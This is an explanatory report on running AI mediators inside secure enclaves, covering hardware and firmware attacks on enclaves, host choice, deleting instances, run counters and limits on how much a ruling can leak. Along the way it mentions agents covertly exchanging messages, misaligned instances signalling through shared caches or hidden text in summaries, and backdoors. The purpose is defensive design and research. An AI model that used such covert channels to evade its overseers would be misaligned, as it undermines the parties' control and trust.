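In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5 and so affects the latest servers.

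*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness in server enclaves, which encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees enough repetitions can work out secrets without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued them, partly because of their performance.

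Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built their attack equipment for under $1,000 with parts available second-hand, compared with the roughly $170,000 estimated in earlier work. They extracted an Intel signing key from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign an attestation for any program on any computer, including one with no enclave. By reusing another machine's GPU attestation, they also passed Nvidia's check while running workloads without protection. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

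In the late-delivery dispute, a customer hosting the arbitrator could therefore extract a key before the hearing and run the arbitrator on an ordinary computer, where the customer can read everything. The customer could still send the supplier an attestation that passes every check in the standard procedure.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another attack, which uses $159 worth of parts to stop some of the processor's writes from reaching memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption hides the contents of memory but does not show whether they are up to date. The attacker needs control of the machine's main software and one brief visit to install the device, and can do everything else through software. On Intel's TDX, the researchers could read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestations.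 The effect on AMD's version was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Intel and AMD both responded to all four attacks by saying that physical access to the machine is outside their threat model, the list of dangers they design against. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware.

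Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors' position is easier to defend for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers, but it does not help a party whose opponent owns the server. Many of the applications Chuang and colleagues examined had this gap, since they used enclaves specifically to avoid trusting the operator.

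### Attacks that need no visit

Other recent attacks on AMD's enclaves use only software. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed one called Fabricked, which exploits a flaw in how the processor sets up its memory protections at startup. It worked every time in their tests. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could use it to read and alter a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. AMD has issued firmware updates.

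XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack on the same part of the processor, with similar results. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reports that another attack, Skyfall, lets a host read protected data. Both attacks require control of the software that manages the virtual machines, and Mior also requires control of the server's start-up firmware. By default, a host controls both the software and the firmware.

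Unlike the interposer attacks, flaws of this kind can often be fixed with an update. The signed plan should therefore set a minimum firmware version, and the firms should check for new warnings just before the hearing. But the researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before they told the public. During those months, a firm that read every published warning would not have known about the flaw, and a host that had discovered it independently could have used it.

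### Who should host the mediator

The attestation alone cannot rule out an attack by the host, so the choice of host matters as much as the choice of processor. The table compares four arrangements, assuming the chipmakers are honest.

| Arrangement | Who could read the files by attacking the hardware | Who could forge the ruling that way | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party hosts | That party | That party | Very little money |
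| A neutral company hosts | The company, its staff, or a state that can compel them | The same | Fees, and accepting the company's jurisdiction |
| Both parties guard one machine | A party that gets past the other's guards | The same | Inspection, guards and travel |
| Two hosts use different makes of processor and compare rulings | Either host | Only the two hosts together | Twice the computing, and files in two places |

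Letting one party host the model makes sense only when the secrets are worth less than the trouble of stealing them. The parts for an attack cost $159, which rules out most commercial disputes, although an attacker also needs considerable skill.

A large cloud company is the obvious neutral host, because it guards its buildings and would lose far more from a proven attack on a customer than a typical dispute is worth. But the firms need to know that the machine is in one of those buildings, which ordinary attestation does not show. Sakurai proposes that the company sign a certificate for the unique number of each of its processors. The firms then check the number in the attestation against the certified ones, which takes a few milliseconds. An attacker who extracts a signing key from his own machine still fails the check, because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to his processor's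 number, which the company has not certified.

Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD issues special signing keys to registered cloud companies. DigiCert (2026), a company that issues digital certificates, has announced an independent attestation service for Google Cloud. That gives the parties someone besides Google to vouch for a machine, but Google's staff still run the data center. Sakurai likewise assumes that the company named on the certificate keeps attackers away from its machines.

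This assumption is weakest when a party is a state. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement or government among the ways an attacker could reach a server. A government negotiating over a border could order a data centre on its territory to let a technician in, and perhaps to keep the visit secret. The other side would want a host in a third country, owned by a company that neither side can pressure. Few companies large enough to run a leading model are likely to qualify.

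Joint custody of the server may suit such cases better. The two sides could choose a server at random from a dealer's stock, have their own engineers inspect it, and lock it in a room that opens only with both sides' keys. Guards from each side would stay until the session ended and the two sides had dealt with any data left in memory. An interposer takes only minutes to install, so the guards could not leave the machine unattended even briefly. The cost would be negligible for a peace negotiation but far too high for a dispute over a late machine part. Joint custody would also be hard to sustain for a mediator that monitors an agreement over several years.

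Once both sides jointly control the room and the software that manages the machine, the enclave becomes a second layer of protection, useful mainly if one side's guards make a mistake. Joint custody does not protect against the chipmaker. If a company based in one negotiating state designed the processor, the other state may suspect a hidden flaw that no inspection of the circuit board would reveal.

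Splitting trust across vendors can help only if an attacker must compromise more than one vendor's part. An ordinary session depends on an Intel or AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU, and a flaw in either can expose the files. If each had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 9.75%, while the chance that both were would be 0.25%. Apple uses two independent roots of trust with the aim of making an attacker compromise both.

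The parties could do something similar by running the same plan on an Intel machine at one host and an AMD machine at another, and accepting the ruling only if the two answers match. The answers are simple to compare when each must be "breach", "no breach" or "cannot decide". If they differ, the case can go to a human. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines to forge a ruling, but could still read the files by compromising either one.

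For reading to also require both machines, the parties would have to run the model on secret shares split between the machines, which would bring back the long running times.

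## Using each instance once and deleting what it learned

After the arbitrator has ruled on the late delivery, its enclave still contains the supplier's emails and the customer's production records. If the same system later handles a dispute between the customer and someone else, it could use what it read in the first case. A designer can prevent this by starting a new instance for each mediation, then deleting it and everything it read. Deleting everything is harder than promising to, because an AI service can keep information in many places.

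### Where information can survive

Running a language model does not change its weights, so the model learns nothing permanent from a conversation. Each answer depends only on the weights and the text the model receives. Any information that remains after a mediation is usually stored in the system around the model.

| Place | What could survive there | What the signed plan can require |
|---|---|---|
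| Weights | Facts from the files, if the provider later trains the model on them | Weights that match the agreed hash, and no training on the inputs |
| Conversation | The files, the ruling and the model's reasoning | A new conversation for each mediation |
| Prompt cache | Partial results that the server keeps to avoid processing the same text twice | No cache shared between mediations |
| GPU memory | Numbers from the last run, until something overwrites them | Clearing the memory before and after each run |
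| Retrieval store | Searchable copies of the documents | A temporary store that disappears with the instance |
| Logs | Inputs, error messages and running times | Only the fields both parties have approved |
| Tools | Sent emails, saved files and searches on outside websites | No tools that can write or send anything |
| Stored snapshots | The whole state of the machine at one moment | No snapshots |
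| The parties | The ruling, and any notes they submit next time | Limits on the output and on later inputs |

Some of these can leak without anyone opening a file. If a server responds faster to text it has already processed, a rival of the supplier could guess a sentence from the supplier's emails, submit it and time the response. A program that fails while reading an email may also copy part of it into a crash report.

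### From a fresh start to key destruction

Shumailov and colleagues suggest keeping a model stateless by resetting it after each computation or by using hardware that cannot store anything between runs. A reset works only if the software clears every place listed in the table. Destroying an encryption key is more reliable because it also makes any copies of the encrypted data unreadable, including copies nobody knows about.

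A single-use arbitrator would start from the approved program and the agreed weights, with nothing else on its disk. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts an enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The key pair the firms use to send their files is also new each time, so a later instance cannot open files meant for an earlier one.

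The instance then reads the files and returns the ruling. If it has to write anything to disk, it encrypts the data with a key that exists only in its memory. It then clears the GPU's memory, erases its private key and shuts down. The host may have recorded all the encrypted traffic, but it cannot get the instance's key later by breaking into the machine.

The plan also has to cover crashes. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) recommends that an interrupted transfer end in refusal or a clean recomputation, and that nothing from an aborted session reach another. If the power fails during the hearing, the firms should start a new instance and send their files again. Resuming the interrupted session would save time but require the kind of stored snapshot the plan forbids.

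### Making deletion credible

An empty disk does not prove that the data is gone, since there may be another copy. The firms have to rely mostly on having checked beforehand that the approved program contains no instruction to save the files and that the attestation matches that program. The instance can also sign a final message when it reaches the deletion step. If the hardware is sound, this message shows that the agreed program reached that step, but it would look the same if the host had broken into the enclave earlier and copied the files.

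A one-time program, which runs on a single input and then never works again, gives a stronger guarantee. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) points out that software alone cannot achieve this, because anyone can copy software and run the copy. The designer needs hardware that changes permanently when the program runs.

In *One-Time Programs made Practical*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2019) built two versions of a one-time program from ordinary parts costing less than $500. In their example, a company sells a device that tests a customer's genome. The company wants to keep its test secret from the customer, who doesn't want to reveal the genome. The device works offline, so it cannot send the genome to the company.

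The simpler version stores a "used" flag in a security chip. When the customer runs the test, the program first checks the flag and stops if it is already set. Otherwise, it sets the flag and then runs the test. Preparing the device took 5.6 seconds and the test took 34 seconds. The other version uses a garbled circuit like the one in the house sale, with two labels for each digit of the customer's input. When the customer takes one label, the device erases the other, so nobody can run the circuit on a different input.

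Because the flag changes at the start, a crash halfway through can leave the customer with no result. Changing it at the end would be worse, since a dishonest customer could read the result and cut the power before the program recorded the run. The design also assumes that the customer won't attempt the most difficult physical attacks, such as imaging the inside of a chip. The prototype is a small program that runs without an operating system and is much simpler than a large language model on a GPU, but a mediator can use the same order of steps.

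### Selling an idea without giving it away

Deletion can make deals possible as well as protect people from leaks. The economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in selling information. A buyer won't pay for an idea without inspecting it, but after inspecting it, the buyer has it and doesn't need to pay.

In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose solving this with AI agents in an enclave. The name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement). The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate a price. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the whole session, so the buyer never sees the invention.

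In their model, an invention is worth ω with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could earn αω without it. If the buyer can steal whatever the inventor reveals, the inventor reveals nothing. The inventor gets αω and the buyer gets nothing. In a secure enclave, the agents can share the extra value equally, which gives the inventor a fraction θ of the total:

θ = (1 + α) / 2.

Suppose the invention is worth $10 million with the buyer's help and $4 million without it. Then α is 0.4 and θ is 0.7, so the price is $7 million. The inventor and the buyer are each $3 million better off than if they had never talked.

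The inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the invention has certain properties. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer might not know what to ask. A buyer looking for a forklift might receive proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, then find after paying that it is an elephant. Proofs can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rivals of the Manhattan Project avoid dead ends. An agent that examines the whole invention and is then destroyed avoids both problems, if it can judge what it sees.

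### How valuable a secret the enclave can hold

Enclaves can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues also calculate how valuable a secret the arrangement can protect. They divide it among several cloud companies so that any k of them could reconstruct it, but fewer could not. If those k companies conspire, they share ω, unless someone detects them, in which case each loses C. With a detection probability of q, conspiring does not pay as long as

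ω ≤ kC × q / (1 − q).

In their example, any three of five companies can reconstruct the secret, and each would lose $7.5 billion in future profits if caught. The chance of detecting a breach at one company is 0.5%, but they assume larger conspiracies are easier to notice, which raises q to 4.4% for three companies. The limit is then about $1 billion. If each breach were no easier to detect in a conspiracy than alone, q would be 1.5% and the limit would fall to about $340 million.

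This calculation covers only the companies' incentives. A technician who sells the secret doesn't lose $7.5 billion, and a government that orders a company to cooperate may lose nothing. Dividing the secret protects it only until the agents need to read it. Then either one enclave has to reassemble it, or several have to run the model on secret shares, which takes a long time.

The agents may also get the price wrong. The model assumes that the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the agreed fraction. Suppose the buyer's agent aims for $7 million but misses by up to $500,000 in either direction. Half of its offers are too low, and the buyer's average gain falls from $3 million to $1.375 million. If it aims for $7.5 million instead, every offer succeeds and the buyer gains $2.5 million on average. Offering slightly more is worthwhile because the inventor's agent would refuse even $6.9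 million, although the inventor could earn only $4 million alone.

A spending limit protects the buyer from larger errors. Stephenson and colleagues find that, without a limit and with an inventor's share of 0.6, the buyer stops gaining on average once errors reach 40% of the highest possible value of an invention. A suitable limit raises that threshold to 60%.

### Who benefits from forgetting

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, apply the idea to other negotiations by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves proof that it has done so. Two hostile generals could inspect each other's weapons, agree on who would win a war, settle on those terms and forget what they had seen. Without the pill, neither would reveal a secret weapon, because the other could refuse to settle and use the knowledge to attack. No such pill exists, but people could negotiate through AI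 agents and then verifiably delete them.

Some AI safety researchers have suggested something similar for bargaining between a developer and a misaligned AI. The AI might have to reveal its plans to show how strong its position is, and the developer might have to reveal its security measures. In a "negotiation box", a delegate for each side would negotiate in a secure environment and publish only the outcome. The developer would then destroy the box and wipe the delegates' memories. The proposal is still a sketch, and the AI would need some way to tell a real box from a trap meant to make it confess.

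Schlegel and Sun also show that forgetting can help a seller who sets prices. A pharmacist sells the same customer one pill a day for two days. She doesn't know how much the customer values each pill, only that every amount between 0 and 100 is equally likely. If she remembers the first day, she charges 30 and raises the price to 60 on the second day for a customer who bought. Customers anticipate this, so only those who value the pill at 60 or more buy on the first day, and she earns 45 on average. If she can prove that she forgets each customer overnight, she charges 50 on both days and earns 50 on average.

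The customers' average gain over the two days, however, falls from 32.5 to 25, because some who would have bought at 30 on the second day can no longer afford to buy. The combined gain also falls, from 77.5 to 75. A party therefore does not always benefit when someone offers to forget its data.

In another of their examples, a tourist offers $4,000 for a rug, and the seller asks $10,000. Both could accept either price, but each pretends to be stubborn and waits for the other to give in. If the tourist visibly forgets how long they have been bargaining, the seller gains nothing by holding out and accepts $4,000. This removes the delay, but the tourist gets almost all the benefit. If only one side's AI can forget in this way, the other side has good reason to object.

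### Whether language models use the protection

These gains depend on the agents sharing more when it is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, first tried to measure this with an app that judges whether two people are compatible, but personal profiles varied too much to score reliably. They then used the board game Diplomacy, where players make secret alliances. They expected the promise of deletion to encourage language models to cooperate, but the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances.

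Bottazzi and Park then tested ten models as agents selling an invention. Each model received the same request for technical details from a buyer's agent under four conditions. They told the selling agent in one condition that it was not in an enclave, and in the other three that it was. In two of those three, the agent also had to call a tool that checked the attestation, which reported success in one condition and failure in the other. They tested each model on ten inventions, with five runs per invention in each condition, for 2,000 runs in total. A judge model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

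| Condition | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enclave | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.587 | 0.629 |
| Enclave claimed | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.894 | 0.750 |
| Enclave claimed, check succeeds | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.926 | 0.219 |
| Enclave claimed, check fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.437 | 0.009 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed than when they had only the claim. A successful check raised the average score by only 0.023, but the effect varied widely between models. Seven models revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more than twice as much, while GPT-4o's score fell by 71%.

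The average rose by 0.142 when the inventor's agent was told, without proof, that it was in an enclave. Anyone can type that claim, so a dishonest buyer could use it to obtain secrets. An agent that becomes more guarded after a successful check loses much of the benefit of deletion.

The experiment has important limits. It ran outside an enclave, with made-up attestation results, and measured a single reply instead of a full negotiation. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the ten sellers. At least half of GPT-4o's replies after a successful check scored zero, so it may have mishandled the tool call rather than distrusted the result. Repeating the study in a real enclave would be difficult because the enclave is supposed to stop researchers from reading the replies. Newer models may also behave differently.

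The results still suggest that a party should use ordinary software, which can check an attestation exactly, to control the release of its files. The agent then has no secrets to reveal in a fake enclave. Once the check succeeds, the software can tell the agent in plain words that the files are safe to share.

### Counting runs without a memory

A mediator that retains nothing cannot limit how many times it is run. Suppose the plan for the house sale allows only one run, because a seller who could repeat it with different limits could work out the buyer's limit. A new instance would have no record of earlier runs, so it could not refuse another. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) describes the same problem with payments: a shop that keeps no records cannot tell whether a customer is reusing a payment token.

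Saving a count to disk doesn't solve this, because a dishonest host can restore an old copy of the disk after each run, which is called a rollback attack. The host can also start several copies of the program at once, which is called a cloning attack. If a password manager allows five guesses, for example, an attacker could use either method to get five more.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 designs for Intel SGX, an older type of enclave that protects a single program, and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 already used counters to prevent rollback. Seven saved nothing to disk, so a host had nothing to roll back, but it could still connect different users to different copies. A stateless mediator has the same weakness. The server enclaves that a large model would use work differently from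 SGX, so the proportion of vulnerable designs may differ.

The single-use keys help here because the buyer encrypts his limit for one instance, and a cloned instance with a different key cannot read it. The seller can get another run only if the buyer sends his limit again. This protection disappears if the parties leave their files with a key server that gives the key to any approved enclave. The host could then start a thousand approved instances, each with the buyer's real limit and a different limit from the seller.

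When both parties take part in every run, they can count the runs themselves. The program can require each of them to sign the instance's public key and the run number. If the plan allows three runs, the buyer refuses to sign a fourth. The host cannot reuse an old signature, because each new instance has a new public key.

An auditor that answers a regulator's questions every week needs an automatic counter, since the company won't want to approve each question. The usual device is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down, as *CRISP* (2024) explains. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) shows how such a counter can prevent the host from restoring an old copy of the stored data or running a second instance. The program starts only if the version number of its stored data matches the counter, and it raises the counter before accepting any request. After that, the stored data no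 longer matches, so a second instance or a program started from an old copy exits. An orderly shutdown makes the numbers match again.

SGX counters allow at most 20 increments a second and wear out with use. These limits are a serious problem for a busy database, but not for an auditor that answers ten questions a week. Availability is a bigger problem, since Briongos and colleagues note that these counters do not exist for SGX in the cloud. Of the 72 designs, 11 relied on an outside party to prevent these attacks, and nine of those used a distributed ledger.

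Counters can also block honest users. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that a program cannot always distinguish a crash from a rollback attack, because either can leave the stored data older than the counter indicates. A counter is also usually tied to one machine, so moving the program to another requires help from someone the parties trust. The plan should specify who can authorise a restart, since that person can also grant extra runs.

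Mittal and Thakkar describe another option, which identifies cheats instead of stopping them. With some forms of electronic cash, spending a coin twice reveals who withdrew it. A company could give the regulator 50 similar tokens, one for each question, and anyone comparing the used tokens would find a duplicate. This might deter a regulator that cares about its reputation, but not a party that needs only one extra answer, because it would have that answer before anyone noticed.

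### Negotiations that last for weeks

Many mediations take more than one session. If the mediator is deleted after each session, the next instance starts with no record of who offered what or which compromises failed. The simplest remedy is for each instance to write a summary for the next one.

A summary can also carry secrets from one instance to another. Its maximum capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible summaries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a 500-token summary can carry up to about 7,800 bits. The buyer's limit in the house sale takes only ten. Most combinations of tokens would be nonsense, so a readable summary carries much less, but it still has plenty of room for a hidden number. The next instance may be able to decode that number without special instructions, since the same model wrote the summary.

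The parties can replace the free text with a form. If a contract has forty clauses and each is open, agreed or dropped, the form can carry at most 63 bits. More importantly, both parties already know the right entry for every clause, so they would notice if the mediator changed one to send a message. But the form leaves out much of what makes a mediator useful, such as its private impression that the supplier would lower its price in return for a longer contract.

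Each party could instead bring its own notes. The supplier would tell the new instance about its interest in a longer contract, and the customer would never see that note. The supplier might misreport the previous instance's messages, so each instance should sign its messages, and the next should accept only signed copies. A party could also hide instructions in its notes, so they need the same input limits as any other document.

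The parties could also keep one instance running until they reach a deal. They would lose nothing between sessions and wouldn't need a summary. But the files would stay in memory for weeks, giving an attacker more time, and one power failure could erase the whole negotiation. This is reasonable for talks that last a few days in a well-guarded building, but riskier for a dispute that takes six months.

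### Losing precedent

Human arbitrators get better with experience, and their earlier decisions help people predict the next one. A single-use arbitrator offers neither benefit. One instance might excuse a supplier for a strike at a subcontractor, and another might hold a different supplier responsible for an almost identical strike a month later. A new instance also can't recognise a customer who submitted forged production records last year.

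The firms can recover some consistency by publishing rulings. A human editor could remove the confidential facts from past cases, and later parties could include the edited rulings in their signed plan. The model would then read the same precedents in every case, and both sides could see them in advance. However, a firm that lost badly may refuse to have its case published, so the published rulings may not be representative. A dispute between two well-known firms may also be recognisable without their names.

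Deletion also makes complaints harder to investigate, since the files that might show why the model ruled as it did no longer exist.

### What new instances have in common

Destroying old instances does not stop those running at the same time from communicating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages. Blocking the network may not be enough if instances share a machine. Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster to let enclaves detect their own clones. Each enclave repeatedly fills part of the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and checks whether another copy has displaced its data. The method was highly accurate even with a demanding program running in the background. If enclaves can detect each other through the cache, two misaligned instances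 might be able to use it to send messages.

The safest arrangement is to give each mediation its own machine. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues chose Intel's Trusted Execution Technology because it stops all other software while the protected program runs. A provider that normally serves many customers from one GPU would have to charge more for this, but the extra cost would be small compared with the value of a large negotiation.

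Separate machines still run the same weights. If the model favours sellers, every new instance will too, and a backdoor that works on one will work on all of them. Instances can even act together without exchanging messages, because identical models tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Deletion prevents the mediator from using the buyer's limit of 600 against him in another sale, but a biased mediator can still set the price at 590 in this one. Running the sale through a hundred new instances would probably produce 590 again.

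## Restricting what the mediator can say and do

A mediator that forgets everything after a run can still reveal a secret through its answer. Encryption and enclaves keep the files from the operator, but the parties are supposed to read the answer. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2018) points out that a trusted third party's answer reveals as much about the inputs as the output of MPC does. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) extends this to secure hardware. To reduce what the answer reveals, the designer has to reduce the number of answers the mediator can give.

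### Counting the possible answers

The limit on a summary passed between instances also applies to any answer the mediator returns. If K different answers are possible, one run can leak at most log₂ K bits. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves this for ordinary programs, and *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (2018) shows that it also holds when the answer is partly random. The limit holds whatever the mediator's reason for choosing an answer, so it covers both a misaligned model trying to send a message and an honest one whose answer happens to be revealing.

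| What the mediator may return | Possible answers | Most that one run can leak |
|---|---|---|
| "Deal" or "no deal" | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Breach", "no breach" or "cannot decide" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Any price from 400 to 600 | 201 | 7.65 bits |
| "No deal", or any price from 0 to 1,023 | 1,025 | 10 bits |
| Forty contract clauses, each in or out | About a trillion | 40 bits |
| 500 tokens of free text | 50,000⁵⁰⁰ | About 7,800 bits |

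Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) explain in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that a leak of ℓ bits multiplies an observer's chance of guessing any secret by at most 2^ℓ. Suppose the seller in the house sale thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,023, so her chance of guessing it is 1 in 1,024. A yes/no answer about any one price raises that chance to 2 in 1,024 on average.

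A single answer can reveal much more than the average answer. If the seller asks for 1,023 and hears "deal", she knows the buyer's limit exactly, although this would happen only once in 1,024 sales. With passwords, an answer usually reveals very little. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that checking one guess at a random 64-bit password leaks almost nothing, because the answer is nearly always "wrong". The same check would leak a full bit if both answers were equally likely.

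The number of bits also doesn't measure how much they matter. Whether the supplier is about to go bankrupt is a one-bit secret, so even a one-word ruling can reveal it.

### Probing with false prices

Suppose the mediator says only "deal" or "no deal". If a seller asking 400 hears "no deal", she learns that the buyer's limit is below 400, which leaves 400 of the 1,024 possible limits. She learns this even if everyone follows the rules, and no technical measure could prevent it without changing the answer.

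A seller who can repeat the run can find the buyer's limit exactly. In this example, the buyer will pay up to 600. The seller first asks for 512 and hears "deal". She then asks for 768 and hears "no deal", so the limit is somewhere from 512 to 767. Each further price halves the range. After trying 640, 576, 608, 592, 600, 604, 602 and 601, she knows the limit is 600. That takes ten runs, and ten yes/no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, limits.

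Leakage adds up in this way even when each question depends on the previous answer. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves that if one run leaks at most k₁ bits and the next at most k₂, the two together leak at most k₁ + k₂. An auditor that answers ten yes/no questions a week could therefore leak up to 520 bits in a year, enough for a message of about a hundred letters. *Quantifying Opacity* (2013) cites an early finding that a system that runs repeatedly, with feedback between runs, can leak information through a code spread over many runs. The parties should limit the total leakage over their whole relationship as well as the leakage from each answer.

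Making the answer binding stops the seller's search. If "deal" commits her to sell at the price she asked, she has to sell the house at 512 after her first question. The first "deal" also ends the runs. With a limit of ten runs, it can come in any of the ten or not at all, so there are only 11 possible histories. The most they can leak falls from 10 bits to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

But a binding answer is not enough if the runs are unlimited. The seller could start at 1,023 and lower her price by one each time. On the 424th run she would hear "deal" at 600, the buyer's maximum, and take the whole gain from the sale. The buyer therefore also needs to limit the number of runs, either by refusing to sign another or by relying on a counter. With a single binding run, a seller who asks for 590 gets it if the buyer's maximum is 600 but loses the sale if it is 580.

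Probing can also happen by accident when the same people take part in several runs. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, studied this for average salaries, prompted by studies of the gender pay gap in Boston. Suppose nine employees earn 50,000 on average, and the average rises to 51,000 when a tenth joins. The total has risen from 450,000 to 510,000, so the tenth earns 60,000, which neither average reveals on its own.

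### Enforcing the limits outside the model

An ordinary program has to sit between the model and the parties and pass on only "breach" or "no breach", because the model may fail to follow an instruction to give only those answers, or may follow an instruction hidden in the evidence. The signed plan should include the program's code.

One way to enforce a menu of permitted answers is constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the program removes those that cannot lead to a permitted answer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this method in FIDES, a system that controls what information an AI agent may act on. FIDES ranks types of output by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers at the bottom, to choices from a list, to free text at the top. A simpler program could let the model write freely, search the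 text for a permitted answer, and send "cannot decide" if it finds none.

In either case the program should send its own copy of the answer. Otherwise, "No breach" and "no breach" would count as two answers, as would two copies of a form with different spacing. Both firms should also receive the same answer, because separate messages would let the mediator choose separately for each.

Error messages can leak information too. If the late-delivery arbitrator can return its three rulings or any of five error messages, it has eight possible outputs and can leak up to 3 bits instead of 1.6. A party might write a document that causes a particular error only when the other side's files contain a certain word. Sending "cannot decide" for every failure removes the five extra outputs, but the firms then can't tell a crash from a hard case.

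The timing of a ruling can reveal more information than the ruling itself. If the arbitrator can finish at any second within an hour, it has 3,600 choices, or 11.8 bits, which is more than the buyer's ten-bit limit. This leak can happen without the model intending it, since longer evidence takes longer to read. Issa and colleagues cite earlier work in which the timing of keystrokes sent over an encrypted connection made a password at least 250 times easier to find. The program should hold every ruling until a fixed time and pad every message to a fixed length, as with encrypted inference.

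Finally, the arbitrator should have no network connection and no tools unless the job requires them. If the program accepts nothing from the model except a ruling, the model cannot write to the buyer's bank, whatever its objective.

### A mediator that says only whether a deal is possible

A sketch posted on a public forum in 2026 applies much of this to negotiations between AI companies. Each company tells a language model in an enclave how long it would pause development, and on what conditions. The model then reports whether a deal is possible. If not, the enclave deletes everything. According to the sketch, a failed negotiation would therefore not harm any company, because none would learn who had blocked the deal or why.

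That claim is too strong. With two companies, each learns from "no deal" that the other would not accept its terms. With three, company A can't tell from one run whether B or C refused. But if A then runs the mediator with B alone and gets "deal", it knows that C was the obstacle. Deleting the enclave's copy of the negotiation doesn't prevent this, because the companies remember both answers.

The sketch's outputs also contain more information than its yes/no description suggests. A successful run returns the minimum conditions for a deal, which could be a page of free text. Another option in the sketch is to tell the companies how close they came, and one such answer reveals as much as ten yes/no answers. In the house sale, a seller who asked for 700 and heard that the two sides were 100 apart would know that the buyer's limit was 600.

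A strict version is more secure. No run leaks more than one bit if the mediator returns one of two words, each group of companies gets one run, and "deal" commits everyone to terms they submitted beforehand. But the sketch uses a language model instead of MPC partly because the model could think of compromises the companies had missed, and a mediator limited to two words can't tell anyone about them. Its remaining advantage is that it can understand conditions written in ordinary language, which is useful because a company may want an exception for safety research that is hard to express as a number.

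The author says the idea is untested and acknowledges that companies might submit false positions to see what comes back. Making the answer binding would discourage this, but companies may be reluctant to commit to a deal that a language model has found.

### Adding noise to the answer

Another way to reduce leakage is to add random error to the answer. Differential privacy, the standard version of this idea, requires that changing one person's data change the probability of any answer by at most a fixed factor. Suppose a program outside the model passes on the true "deal" or "no deal" with probability ¾ and reverses it otherwise. Whatever the buyer's limit, each answer has a probability of either ¾ or ¼, so the factor is 3.

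The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of each answer's highest possible probability. Here it is log₂(¾ + ¾), or about 0.58 bits, compared with 1 bit without the noise. The noise also garbles any message that a misaligned model encodes in its answer.

The drawback is that one answer in four is wrong, so the seller at 400 and the buyer at 600 would lose a good sale a quarter of the time, and a pair with no possible deal would be told "deal" just as often. The protection also weakens with repetition. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) proves that as independent noisy answers accumulate, the total leakage approaches its maximum exponentially fast. A seller who asks about the same price 21 times and trusts the majority answer will be right more than 99% of the time. About 210 runs would probably give her the buyer's exact limit.

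Noise works much better for statistics about many people. If a firm has 1,000 employees and nobody earns more than 200,000, one person's salary can change the average by at most 200. Random noise of about that size gives each employee some protection and hardly changes the average. In a two-party sale, the buyer's limit determines half of the outcome, so noise large enough to hide it would make the price meaningless. Ah-Fat and Huth, who distort outputs in a related way, suggest their method for statistics and financial audits but say voters would hardly tolerate it in an election.

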